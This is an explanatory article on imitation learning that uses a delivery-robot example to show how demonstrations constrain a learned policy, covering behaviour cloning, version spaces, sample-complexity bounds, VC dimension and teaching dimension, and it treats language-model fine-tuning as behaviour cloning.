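# How far a set of demonstrations fixes the policy an imitation learner ends up with

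## Demonstrations, policies and what it means to constrain a learner

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recorded examples of others acting. The examples may come from a driver, a person writing answers to questions, or another program. Engineers use it when a behavior is easier to show than to specify. For example, Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that demonstrating a robotic grasp is simple, while designing a numerical score that would produce good grasping can be hard. But the examples are finite, and the program must later act in situations that none of them contains. It can therefore match every example and still, in a new situation, act in a way that nobody demonstrated or wanted.

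The usual historical starting point is Pomerleau's work on autonomous driving. *ALVINN* (1988) describes a small neural network that steered a Carnegie Mellon test van after training on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes how the network learned from a human driver in about five minutes.

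### States, actions and episodes

Most of the theory treats a task as a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, an action is one of the options available in that state, and an episode is a run of H steps, where H is called the horizon. The first state is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. At each step the agent takes an action and earns a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

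Suppose a delivery robot carries a parcel down an office corridor with twenty sections. In each section the robot goes either fast or slow, so the horizon is 20 and there are two actions. A state consists of the section number and whether the floor there is dry or wet, which makes 40 states. The robot earns a reward of 1 at the end if the parcel arrives intact, and 0 otherwise.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. "Fast on dry floors, slow on wet ones" is a deterministic policy because it gives exactly one action per state. A stochastic policy gives probabilities instead, such as a 90% chance of going fast. Either kind covers all 40 states, including any the robot will never be in, which causes much of the difficulty in determining a policy from demonstrations. The value of a policy, written J, is the average total reward it earns per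 episode.

Now suppose an operator steers the robot by remote control through 100 deliveries in a dry week. The operator is the expert. Each delivery yields a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and each pair of a state and the operator's action in it is a demonstration. The dataset holds 2,000 demonstrations. Foster and colleagues stress that the expert's policy can be any policy and need not be optimal.

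The dataset contains no rewards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies several versions of the problem. In the most basic one, the learner gets only the trajectories and cannot try out actions or ask the expert anything. Its score is still the reward it would earn under a reward function it never observes. The usual measure is the regret, J(expert) − J(learner), which is zero when the learner earns as much as the expert and can be negative when the expert is poor.

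### Behaviour cloning and the policy class

The simplest way to get a policy from a dataset is behaviour cloning. It treats every demonstration as a labelled example, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label, and trains the policy with ordinary supervised learning, the same family of methods used to train programs to label photographs.

The learner needs a way to score candidate policies. It can count mistakes, meaning the demonstrations in which the candidate's action differs from the expert's. Or it can use the logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/p) over the demonstrations, where p is the probability that the candidate gives to the expert's action. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of zero makes the loss infinite. The two scores can favour different policies when the expert's actions vary.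 If the operator had slowed down past the canteen door in 30 of the 100 deliveries, counting mistakes would favour a robot that always goes fast there, while the logarithmic loss would favour one that slows down 30% of the time. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to copying the expert's observed frequencies in each recorded state (provided the learner can choose freely state by state).

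Minimising the logarithmic loss also means choosing the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most probable, as Foster and colleagues show in a short derivation. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the environment's probabilities (for the starting state and each transition) and the policy's probabilities (for each action, given its state). The environment's probabilities are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect the ranking, and the learner can clone the operator without knowing anything about how the corridor behaves.

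A learner can output only a limited set of policies, called its policy class. Engineers determine this set when they choose a model and its inputs, often without listing the policies in it. A lookup table that can assign either speed to each of the robot's 40 states allows 2⁴⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.1 trillion. A class that sets one speed for all dry floors and one for all wet floors contains four.

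Realizability is the assumption that the expert's policy belongs to the class. Both of the robot's classes satisfy it if the operator attends only to the floor. If the operator also slows down on hearing footsteps, and the robot has no microphone, neither class contains the operator's policy, and theorists call both classes misspecified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from practice: an expert whose choices depend on the whole history, copied by a model that sees only the present state, and a model too small to represent all the text on the internet.

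Realizability means that the class contains the expert's policy, but the data may not be enough to find it there. A larger class is more likely to contain that policy but harder to narrow down to it. In the class of four, the dry-week demonstrations rule out the two policies that go slow on dry floors. The version space (the set of policies in the class that agree with every demonstration) then contains the operator's own policy and "always fast". Each makes zero mistakes on 2,000 demonstrations. Suppose the learner outputs "always fast".

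### Four senses of "the data fix the policy"

Whether the demonstrations did their job now depends on what one wanted from them, and there are four candidates that people easily run together.

*Full agreement* means that the learner acts as the expert would in every state, or chooses actions with the same probabilities if the expert is stochastic. The always-fast robot doesn't meet this standard, because the operator would have slowed down in the 20 wet states. Rajaraman and colleagues base their lower bounds on this gap. A learner that treats each state separately has no information about the expert's policy in states missing from the data, so its actions there are arbitrary. Pomerleau anticipated this problem on real roads, where a driver who keeps to the middle never shows how to steer back to it. His software shifted each camera image sideways to produce 14 more and adjusted the steering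 direction to match.

*Agreement on the expert's path* is a much weaker requirement. The learner has to act like the expert only in the states that the expert visits, and frequent states count for more than rare ones. The robot meets this requirement fully. It starts where the operator started and does what the operator did at every step, so as long as the floors stay dry, it never reaches a state in which the two would act differently.

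*Equal reward* means that the regret is zero or close to it, and it follows from agreement on the expert's path. Foster and colleagues prove a bound that makes the link exact. Let the expert act for one episode, ask at each step what the learner would have done, and call q the probability that the two differ at least once. If the total reward in an episode always lies between 0 and R, then

regret ≤ R × q.

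The reasoning is easiest to see for deterministic policies. The two episodes are identical until the first difference, so an episode with no difference gives the same reward, and an episode with one reduces the reward by at most R. This bound counts whole episodes, whereas bounds based on the error rate per step include a factor of the horizon because errors can compound over an episode. If the robot's corridor is always dry, q is zero and so is the regret.

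A more realistic corridor is occasionally wet, say in one delivery out of a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that 100 recorded deliveries contain no wet floor is then about 90%, so the operator's dry week is the expected result. With R = 1, the regret of the always-fast robot is at most 0.001, which most engineers would call a success. But R is the range of the total reward, so it has to cover the worst episode. If a skid can injure somebody, and the reward function assigns −500 to that, R becomes 501. If the robot then skids on every wet floor, its regret is 0.501 per delivery, about half of what the operator earns. The policy and the data are the same as before, so whether "nearly the same reward" is reassuring depends on the penalty that the reward function assigns to rare events.

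Equal reward does not imply that two policies agree. A robot that moves slowly through all twenty sections also delivers its parcel intact, so it earns the same reward as the operator even though it acts differently at every step. If the reward also increased with speed, the two would earn different amounts.

The last sense is *doing what the demonstrator intended*. The operator presumably wanted the robot to deliver parcels without sliding into anyone, on any floor. The demonstrations are consistent with that wish but don't convey it, and the always-fast robot will go against it the first time the floor is wet. So the robot agrees with the operator on the operator's path and earns the same reward in the dry corridor, but it doesn't achieve full agreement or do what the operator intended.

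Full agreement with the expert would correct the robot's behaviour on wet floors, but it would not ensure in general that the robot does what the operator intends, because the expert may be bad at the job. If the operator brakes late and scrapes a door frame once in ten deliveries, a perfect clone does the same. A robot that departed from the operator's behaviour to avoid the frame would serve the operator's purpose better.

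The right reward function captures part of the demonstrator's intent, but a learner with zero regret under it may still not do what the demonstrator wanted. Regret compares the learner with the expert, who may fall short of their own aims. It is also an average over the environment that produced the data. In a corridor that is never wet, the always-fast robot would have zero regret even if the reward function penalized skids perfectly, but the operator's wish also covered wet corridors.

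### Fine-tuning a language model is behaviour cloning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training the model on a very large amount of text, developers commonly fine-tune it on example answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the fine-tuning dataset as pairs of a prompt and an expert response, where the expert is typically a person and sometimes a larger, well-trained model. They call the source of the responses the expert policy.

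The robot's terms apply exactly to a language model. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, and the horizon is the length of the answer. One of the examples in Zeng and colleagues pairs a question about the capital of the US with the answer "Washington, DC". This pair is one trajectory but several demonstrations. The first shows the model which token to write after the question, the second shows which token to write after the question and that first token, and so on. The training loss is the logarithmic loss from above, summed over the tokens of the answer. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same formulation, with the prefix as the state and the possible next tokens as the actions, and Rohatgi and colleagues state that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning. Practitioners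 also use the name, as in *Agentic Proposing* (2026), which applies "behavioral cloning" to fine-tuning a model on a teacher's trajectories of reflections and tool calls.

In text generation, each state contains everything that has happened in the episode, whereas the robot's section number in the corridor doesn't record how fast it got there. For processes of this kind, Rohatgi and colleagues show that the largest regret any reward function could produce, with total rewards between 0 and 1, equals the total variation distance between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of texts. A learner that is close to the expert in this distance also earns close to the expert's reward under every such reward function. For text, then, equal reward under all reward functions is equivalent to agreement on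 the expert's path.

The guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the prompts, because the distance is an average over that distribution. The equation does not constrain the model's answers to other kinds of question. A low training loss also does not ensure that the distance is small, because every state during fine-tuning consists of a prompt and the expert's words so far, whereas in use the model continues from its own words. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that behaviour that looks robust on curated text may be brittle on the model's own continuations.

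Demonstrations cannot secure full agreement by covering every state. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, so a single prompt has about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token continuations. Each is a state in which the policy must supply a next token, and any dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them. In the remaining states, a fine-tuned model's behavior depends on which policies its class contains and which of those the training procedure selects.

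## Version spaces: the policies that a dataset leaves open

The version space, the set of policies that still fit the demonstrations, has an exact definition. Write Π for the policy class and D for the dataset. If the policies are deterministic, the version space is

VS(Π, D) = {π in Π : π(s) = a for every demonstration (s, a) in D}.

The version space consists of the policies that give the expert's action in every recorded state. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, proposed the idea for programs that learn general rules from positive and negative examples, and discussed it in relation to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. His method keeps every rule that fits the examples, so the program never has to backtrack when a new example contradicts its current guess.

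*Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2020) writes each update as an intersection. The new version space contains the policies in the old one that agree with the new demonstration. The version space can therefore never grow, and the order of the demonstrations does not affect the final set.

### A lookup table and two simpler classes

Without the delivery robot's floor sensor, a state is just a section number. With 20 sections and two speeds, a lookup table can hold any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. If each demonstration shows the operator's speed in one section, the first removes exactly half of the policies, those with the other speed in that section. Each demonstration in a new section halves the set again, while a repeat changes nothing. After 19 different sections, two policies remain, and they differ only in their speed for the twentieth.

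With this class, the demonstrations carry no information about any section they don't show. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997) gives the general argument. If a policy is in the version space, reversing its action in one unseen state gives another policy that agrees with every demonstration, so that policy is in the version space too. Half the policies in the version space therefore choose each action in that state, and a vote among them always ties. The learner must see every state demonstrated before only one policy in such a class remains.

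Now suppose that engineers divide the corridor into four stretches of five sections, and the class contains only policies in which all sections of a stretch share a speed. The class then has 16 policies. One demonstration fixes the speed for five sections, and four demonstrations, one in each stretch, fix it for all twenty.

Or suppose that the robot goes fast up to some section and slow from there to the end. This class has 21 policies, from "always slow" to "always fast". If the operator goes slow in section 8, the learner can conclude that the operator also goes slow in sections 9 to 20. That one demonstration settles 13 sections and leaves eight policies. If the operator then goes fast in section 3, five policies remain, which differ in whether the last fast section is 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. A program doesn't need to list them. It can store the slowest and the fastest of the five, since everything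 between them also fits, and Mitchell's candidate-elimination algorithm does the same for more complicated classes. (Sections 7 and 8 alone would have left a single policy, which is why it pays to choose demonstrations deliberately.)

The conclusion about sections 9 to 20 depends on the policy class, and the operator never confirmed it. Suppose the operator actually slows down only for the canteen, in sections 8 to 10, and then speeds up again. All five remaining policies go slow in section 15, so all five are wrong. A demonstration from section 15 would empty the version space. The engineers would then know there was a problem, but they would still have to find its cause, because errors in the examples can also empty the set, as Mitchell's chapter notes.

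### Where the remaining policies disagree

The five remaining policies differ only in sections 4 to 7. These sections form the region of disagreement, the states in which at least two policies in the version space choose different actions. Outside this region, it makes no difference which policy the learner outputs. Mitchell's chapter illustrates this with a program that learns on which days a man enjoys his favourite water sport. After four examples, six rules still fit, but all six give the same answer for some new days. That answer is as reliable as if only one rule remained, provided the class contains the correct rule and the examples contain no errors.

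A classifier can decline to answer inside the region, but a robot that reaches section 5 has to act, and the demonstrations don't determine how. Researchers who study teaching make different assumptions about how the learner chooses from the version space. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) describe a "worst-case" model, in which the learner may pick any member, and others in which it prefers some members, such as those closest to its current guess. Such a preference is an inductive bias, and two learners with the same class and data can end up with different policies if their biases differ.

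The size of the version space is a poor guide to how much the disagreement between its policies matters. If only two policies remain but they choose different speeds in a section where forklifts cross the corridor, a learner that picks one at random has an even chance of choosing the wrong speed there. If 1,024 policies remain but differ only in ten sections where a speed limiter holds the robot to the slow speed whatever it selects, all 1,024 move the robot in the same way. The engineers would learn more by estimating how often the robot enters the region of disagreement and how much harm a wrong action there would do.

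### How long a wrong policy survives

The example so far shows which policies a given dataset removes. If the states are drawn at random, we can also calculate how many demonstrations will probably be enough to remove every seriously wrong policy.

Suppose each demonstration shows the expert's action in a state drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. A policy is bad if its probability of disagreeing with the expert on a state drawn from this distribution is above ε. A bad policy matches one demonstration with probability below 1 − ε, so it matches all n, and stays in the version space, with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.05, this bound is about 60% for 10 demonstrations and 0.6% for 100.

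But a large class may contain a great many bad policies, and the learner could output any that survives. The probability that at least one survives is no greater than the sum of their separate survival probabilities. There are at most |Π| bad policies, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, so the sum is at most |Π|(1 − ε)ⁿ. This in turn is at most |Π|e^(−εn). To keep it below a chosen failure probability δ, it is enough that

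n ≥ (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many demonstrations, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no bad policy remains in the version space. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides based on Mitchell's textbook, attributes the result to Haussler's *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (1988).

The guarantee covers every consistent learner, meaning every learner that always outputs a policy from the version space. In *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, Haussler (1986) had already made the same point about a related bound. If a hypothesis fits a large enough sample, one can be confident that its error is small, however one found it. So the engineers don't need to know how the learner chooses among the policies that fit the data, as long as they know the class and check that the chosen policy is one of them.

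For the lookup table, ln|Π| is 13.86. With ε = δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, and the formula gives about 337 demonstrations. The formula uses the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the class adds only about 14 demonstrations. Halving the permitted error doubles the total. The class of 21 policies, in which the robot slows down once and stays slow, needs about 121 demonstrations.

Yet 20 chosen demonstrations, one per section, identify the lookup-table policy completely. Even uniform random draws take only about 72 on average to show all 20 sections. The first draw always shows a new section, but the last missing section takes 20 further draws on average. Being 95% sure of seeing every section takes 117 uniform draws, so the stricter guarantee doesn't account for most of the difference.

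The bound is larger mainly because it uses so little information. It treats every bad policy as wrong on only 5% of draws, but most of the million policies are wrong in about half of the sections, so with uniform draws a single demonstration removes such a policy about half the time. The bound also has to hold for every distribution, including very uneven ones. If one section comes up once in 10,000 draws, the learner needs 10,000 draws on average to see it. The bound is still 337, because a policy that is wrong only in that section has an error far below 5%. The formula is also loose for the water-sport problem in the slides. With 973 possible rules, a permitted error of 10% and 95% confidence, it gives 98.8 examples, although only 96 different kinds of day exist.

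The formula gives no useful bound for an infinite class. Suppose that the robot measures its exact distance along the corridor and slows down once, at a point that could be anywhere. The class then contains infinitely many policies, but one demonstration still settles the speed at every point beyond it or at every point before it. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, show that a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension is the essential condition for learning from random examples under any distribution. For a class with two actions, this dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains every combination of actions. The lookup table has dimension 20, because it can combine the speeds in all 20 sections freely. The slow-down-once policies have dimension 1, because none of them goes slow at one point and fast at a later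 one. For a class of dimension 1, a bound in the slides gives about 1,700 demonstrations at the same ε and δ, which is far more than 337 but applies even though the class is infinite.

All these counts assume independent demonstrations. Consecutive steps of one delivery are not independent, so the counts don't apply directly to recorded trajectories. Splitting the trajectories into separate state-action pairs, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes, doesn't make the steps independent.

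### Many parameter settings, one policy

The symbol |Π| counts policies, but a program stores a policy as a set of numbers called parameters, and many settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the robot goes slow whenever the section number exceeds a stored number θ. Setting θ to 7.2 or 7.9 makes no difference, because the first slow section is 8 either way. No demonstration can distinguish the two settings, and none needs to, because the robot behaves the same under both.

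In the water-sport example, a rule has six slots, one for each attribute of a day, and each slot can require a particular value, accept any value or accept none. Mitchell's chapter counts 5,120 ways of filling the slots but only 973 different rules. A rule with any slot that accepts nothing rejects every day, so the 4,148 ways of filling the slots that include one are all equivalent.

Counting the written forms instead of the rules still gives a valid bound, but a looser one of about 115 examples instead of 98.8. The difference is small here, but in neural networks, which can have billions of parameters, the number of possible settings can be enormous and a poor guide to how many policies the demonstrations leave open. Two trained networks with entirely different parameters may also be the same policy, so engineers who want to know whether the data settled the robot's behaviour should compare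 the networks' actions rather than their parameters.

### When the expert's actions vary

Exact agreement stops working as a test if the expert does different things in the same state. No deterministic policy matches the operator who slowed down past the canteen door in 30 of 100 deliveries, so a class of deterministic policies has an empty version space. By contrast, any stochastic policy that gives both speeds some probability could have produced the recordings, and no amount of data will strictly rule it out.

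*Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) extended the method to inconsistent data but still worked with sets of classifiers. For a stochastic expert, the more common approach is to rank policies by their likelihood (the probability they assign to the recorded actions), as the logarithmic loss does. If a policy slows down at the canteen with probability p, and the deliveries are independent, its likelihood is p³⁰(1 − p)⁷⁰. This is highest at p = 0.3 and about 3,700 times lower at p = 0.5, so the recordings are strong evidence against a robot that slows down half the time. At p = 0.25 the likelihood is still more than half its maximum, so 100 deliveries barely distinguish that policy from the best one.

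Engineers can turn the ranking back into a set by choosing a cutoff. If they keep every policy whose likelihood is within a factor of ten of the highest, p can be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.40. More deliveries would narrow this range, but its edges would still depend on the chosen factor. Engineers don't need a cutoff for deterministic policies, because each has a likelihood of 1 if it is in the version space and 0 if it isn't.

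If the policy class treats each state separately, likelihood alone does not narrow the choice of actions in states without demonstrations. *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (Syed, 2012) adds a prior, a probability given to each policy before any data arrive. The prior is higher for policies that earn more reward in a rough model of the task. The algorithm then looks for a policy that scores well on the prior and the likelihood combined, which sped up learning in Syed's experiments. In a state that the mentor never demonstrated, however, the rough model may be the only basis for favouring one action over another, so the result there can only be as good as the model.

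### States that the demonstrations could not contain

The error in the bound is a probability under the distribution that supplied the demonstrations. If the robot has its floor sensor back but all the recordings come from a dry corridor, "always fast" has zero error under their distribution and remains consistent with n demonstrations with probability (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1. A million more dry recordings would not rule it out. The bound would still hold, because "always fast" is not a bad policy under that distribution.

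If one demonstration in a thousand comes from a wet floor, the engineers would need about 3,000 independent demonstrations to have a 95% chance of recording at least one wet floor.

Haussler's guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that the demonstrations and the states in which the policy will act both come from it. If the robot moves to a building with a leaking roof, the engineers can't use either the 337 or the 3,000 to judge how often it will go wrong there. If they deliberately recorded the operator on a wet floor, one recording would be enough to rule out "always fast".

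## Teaching dimension: the fewest demonstrations that leave one policy

In the class of four policies, one demonstration on a dry floor and one on a wet floor leave only the operator's policy, which the 2,000 demonstrations from the dry week could not do. But whoever chooses these two must already know how the operator behaves on both kinds of floor. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how small a dataset can be when such a helpful teacher picks every example.

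A teaching set for a policy π is a dataset after which π is the only policy left in the version space. The teaching dimension of π is the size of its smallest teaching set:

TD(π, Π) = min { |D| : VS(Π, D) = {π} }.

The teaching dimension of a whole class, TD(Π), is the number of demonstrations a perfect teacher needs for the hardest policy to teach in that class. The teacher may pick different states for different target policies.

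Goldman and Kearns accept a dataset as a teaching set only if every consistent learner ends up with the target. Without this condition, the teacher and the learner could agree on a code. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching based Parameters*, describe a simple code: both sides number the policies and the examples, and the teacher conveys policy 7 by showing example 7. The robot would then look up the section number in a list, and the operator's speed in that section would make no difference.

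### Policies that are easy or hard to teach

The class of 21 policies in which the robot slows down at most once and then stays slow has a teaching dimension of 2. To teach a policy that switches from fast to slow, the operator demonstrates the last fast section and the first slow one. "Always slow" needs only a demonstration in the first section, and "always fast" needs only one in the last.

Another class of 21 policies contains "always fast" and the 20 policies that go slow in exactly one section. The operator can teach "slow only in section 8" with one demonstration, by going slow in section 8, because no other policy in the class does that. To teach "always fast", the operator has to demonstrate all 20 sections, because going fast in a section rules out only the policy that goes slow there, so the teaching dimension is 20. Goldman and Kearns point out that no class of 21 policies can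 have a higher one, because a teacher can always find a demonstration that rules out at least one more wrong policy.

Yet both classes have a Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of 1, because neither contains all four combinations of speeds for any two sections. The VC dimension determines roughly how many random demonstrations a learner needs for a small error, whereas the teaching dimension is the number of chosen demonstrations it needs for no error. A policy with one slow section differs from "always fast" in 5% of the corridor, so engineers who tolerate a 5% error on uniformly drawn sections need no demonstrations to teach "always fast" in this class. They need all 20 demonstrations if they must be certain that the robot won't slow down in any section.

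The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns construct a class that, with 16 policies, fits the corridor's 20 sections exactly. Each policy, numbered 0 to 15, goes slow in a different one of the first 16 sections and fast in the other 15, and its speeds in the last four sections give its number in binary. Together the policies cover every combination of speeds in those four sections, so the VC dimension is 4. The teaching dimension is only 1, because one demonstration in the section where a policy goes slow, among the first 16, identifies that policy.

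| Class of policies | Number of policies | VC dimension | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |
| One speed per stretch of five sections | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow down once and stay slow | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| At most one slow section | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| One slow section plus a binary number | 16 | 4 | 1 |

A single policy can make a class's teaching dimension high. If the engineers drop "always fast" from the class of policies with at most one slow section, one demonstration is enough to identify any of the 20 remaining policies. Goldman and Kearns prove that every class whose teaching dimension is as high as its size allows contains a policy whose removal lowers the teaching dimension to 1. By contrast, removing one policy can lower the VC dimension by at most 1.

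A teacher often does best with demonstrations that are nearly identical. Suppose the robot has ten sensors that each read yes or no. For each sensor, a policy requires a yes, requires a no or ignores the reading, and the robot goes slow exactly when all the requirements are met. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies over 1,024 states. If the operator goes slow exactly when the floor is wet and a person is near, four demonstrations are enough to identify the policy. In the first two, the floor is wet, a person is near and the operator goes slow. The other eight readings are all reversed between these two demonstrations, so none of them can matter. The third repeats the first with a dry floor, and the fourth repeats it with no person near. The operator goes fast both times, so both conditions are necessary. Goldman and Kearns show that a rule of this kind with r conditions takes r + 2 demonstrations,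 or r + 1 if it uses every sensor.

Finding the smallest teaching set can be much harder than checking one. For each state, the teacher can list the wrong policies that a demonstration there would remove, then find the fewest lists that together contain every wrong policy. Goldman and Kearns prove that this is the same task as the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A greedy teacher, who always picks the state that removes the most remaining wrong policies, works quickly and finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

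### Two boards out of 15,624

Listing the wrong policies is impossible if there are infinitely many. In *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem for policies that score each action with a weighted sum. Each action a in state s has a list of numbers, its features, written φ(s, a). The policy multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. The weights can be any real numbers, and learning means finding suitable ones.

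Their main example is a game on a board with six slots. Each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, which differ in their number of edges. An entirely empty board doesn't count, so there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 boards. The player must take the diamond with the most edges and, in a tie, the one furthest to the right. The learner sees two features of each slot: its number, from 1 to 6, and the number of edges on its diamond, which is zero for an empty slot. The score of a slot is therefore

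w₁ × slot number + w₂ × edges.

Two demonstrations are enough to teach the rule. On one board, slots 1 and 6 each hold a square, the rest are empty, and the teacher takes slot 6. The learner's weights must therefore score slot 6 higher, so 6w₁ + 4w₂ > w₁ + 4w₂, and w₁ is positive. On the other board, slot 1 holds a square and slot 6 a triangle, and the teacher takes slot 1. The weights must therefore satisfy w₁ + 4w₂ > 6w₁ + 3w₂, so w₂ is greater than 5w₁.

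Any weights that meet these two conditions give the correct choice on all 15,624 boards. If several diamonds tie for the most edges, the one furthest right scores highest because w₁ is positive. A diamond with fewer edges loses more than 5w₁ in score for the missing edges and gains at most 5w₁ from its position, because it can be at most five slots further right than the correct one. Infinitely many weights meet the conditions, including w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10, and they all give the same policy.

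Neither board alone fixes the policy. A learner shown only the board with two squares could still use w₁ = w₂ = 1, and would then prefer a triangle in slot 6 (score 9) to a square in slot 1 (score 5). A learner shown only the board with a square and a triangle could use w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 10, which breaks ties to the left.

No other single board could replace these two. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, identifies the boards that establish each condition. To establish exactly that w₁ is positive, the teacher must take a diamond with the same number of edges as another one to its left. To establish exactly that w₂ exceeds 5w₁, the teacher must take slot 1 while slot 6 holds a diamond with one edge fewer. No board can do both, because no slot lies to the left of slot 1.

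If the four kinds of diamond have three, four, five and six edges, a teacher who drew boards uniformly at random instead of choosing them would need about 44 on average to get both kinds of necessary board. A tie for the most edges appears on 7,824 boards, but only 353 have the correct choice in slot 1 and a diamond with one fewer edge in slot 6.

The two boards suffice only because of the policy class. Neither board contains a diamond with five or six edges, but the learner still plays correctly with those diamonds because its score has to rise by the same amount for every additional edge. A learner with a lookup table would need demonstrations on all 15,624 boards.

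### Teaching every linear learner at once

In general, each demonstration gives one inequality for every action the teacher rejected. If the teacher takes action a in state s and rejects b, the weights w must satisfy w · ψ > 0, where ψ = φ(s, a) − φ(s, b) is the difference between the two actions' feature lists and the dot stands for the weighted sum. The version space is the set of weights that satisfy every inequality. It is a cone, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the actions rank. In the diamond game, the cone is the wedge where w₁ > 0 and w₂ > 5w₁.

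Bharti and colleagues want one dataset that teaches the target policy to every consistent linear learner, however it chooses among the weights that fit the data. The perceptron (an early algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake) is one such learner. Teaching all of these learners is equivalent to teaching one that keeps the entire version space, which is the set of all weights that fit, and may output any policy in it. Every other consistent learner keeps some part of that space, so if all the weights in the space give the target policy, every consistent learner ends up with that policy. Conversely, a dataset that teaches every consistent learner must also teach the version-space learner, because that learner is itself consistent.

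Some of these inequalities follow from others. If w · x and w · y are both positive, then so is w · (x + y). A difference vector therefore adds no information if it is a sum of positive multiples of others. The difference vectors for all states, together with all sums of their positive multiples, form a second cone. Its edges are the extreme rays, the directions that can't be produced by adding vectors that point in other directions. Bharti and colleagues prove that a set of demonstrations teaches the target policy if and only if it gives at least one difference vector on each extreme ray. The diamond game has two extreme rays. The board with two squares gives (5, 0), which lies on one, and the board with a square and a triangle gives (−5, 1), which lies on the other.

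Their algorithm, TIE (Teach using Iterative Elimination), works in two stages. It first checks, for each difference vector in turn, whether any weights could violate that vector's inequality while satisfying all the others. If none could, the vector is redundant and the algorithm deletes it. Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. At the end of this stage, one vector remains for each extreme ray.

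In the second stage, TIE looks for the smallest set of states whose demonstrations cover all those rays. This is again a set cover problem, but a finite one. With two actions, a demonstration gives only one difference vector and can cover only one ray, so the teacher picks one state per ray. With more than two actions, one demonstration can cover several rays. Bharti and colleagues show that any set cover problem can be written in this form, with a state for each set and a ray for each element, so finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard in general.

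A greedy version, which always picks the state that covers the most uncovered rays, runs in polynomial time. Bharti and colleagues state that its teaching set is at most log(|A| − 1) times as large as the smallest one, where |A| is the number of actions. This can't be exactly right, because with three actions and natural logarithms the factor is 0.69, which would make the greedy set smaller than the smallest possible one. The standard bound for greedy covering is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, where k is the largest number of rays that a single state covers. With six actions, k is at most 5 and the factor is at most about 2.3.

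Bharti and colleagues also tried the greedy version on a task from a platform that teaches children to program. A turtle stands in a square maze, facing one of four directions, and the learner assembles code blocks that take the turtle to a goal. The blocks are "turn left", "turn right", "move forward" and a set of repeat blocks, each of which moves the turtle forward a fixed number of times, from three up to one less than the width of the maze. The target policy produces the shortest code. The learner's features describe where the goal lies relative to the turtle.

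A five-by-five maze has five kinds of block and 2,400 combinations of turtle position, direction and goal before any code is written. The greedy algorithm found a smallest teaching set of five demonstrations, one for each kind of block. Bharti and colleagues trained a perceptron, a logistic regression and a support vector machine on this set, and all three earned as much reward as the target policy. This agrees with the theorem, but the result was almost certain in advance because the features make the target policy linear and all three learners are consistent.

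In another of their tasks, an artificial problem with states numbered 2 to n, the teacher can leave out only fewer than half of the states. Each state s covers rays that point to the corners of a regular polygon with s corners. State 6 covers everything that states 2 and 3 cover, so the teacher can leave those two out, but the teacher must include every state with no larger multiple in the list. With n = 44, the smallest teaching set contains 22 of the 43 states.

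### Teaching one particular learner

A teacher who knows how a learner chooses among the policies that fit can often use fewer demonstrations. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with a threshold on a line. In our example, the robot that measures its exact distance is now in a 100-metre corridor, where the operator goes fast up to the 70-metre mark and slow after it. Any finite dataset leaves a gap between the last fast demonstration and the first slow one. The threshold could be anywhere in this gap, so no finite teaching set exists and the teaching dimension is infinite.

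A support vector machine (SVM) needs only two demonstrations. It is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, which on a line is the midpoint between them. If the operator goes fast at 69 metres and slow at 71, the SVM puts the threshold at 70.

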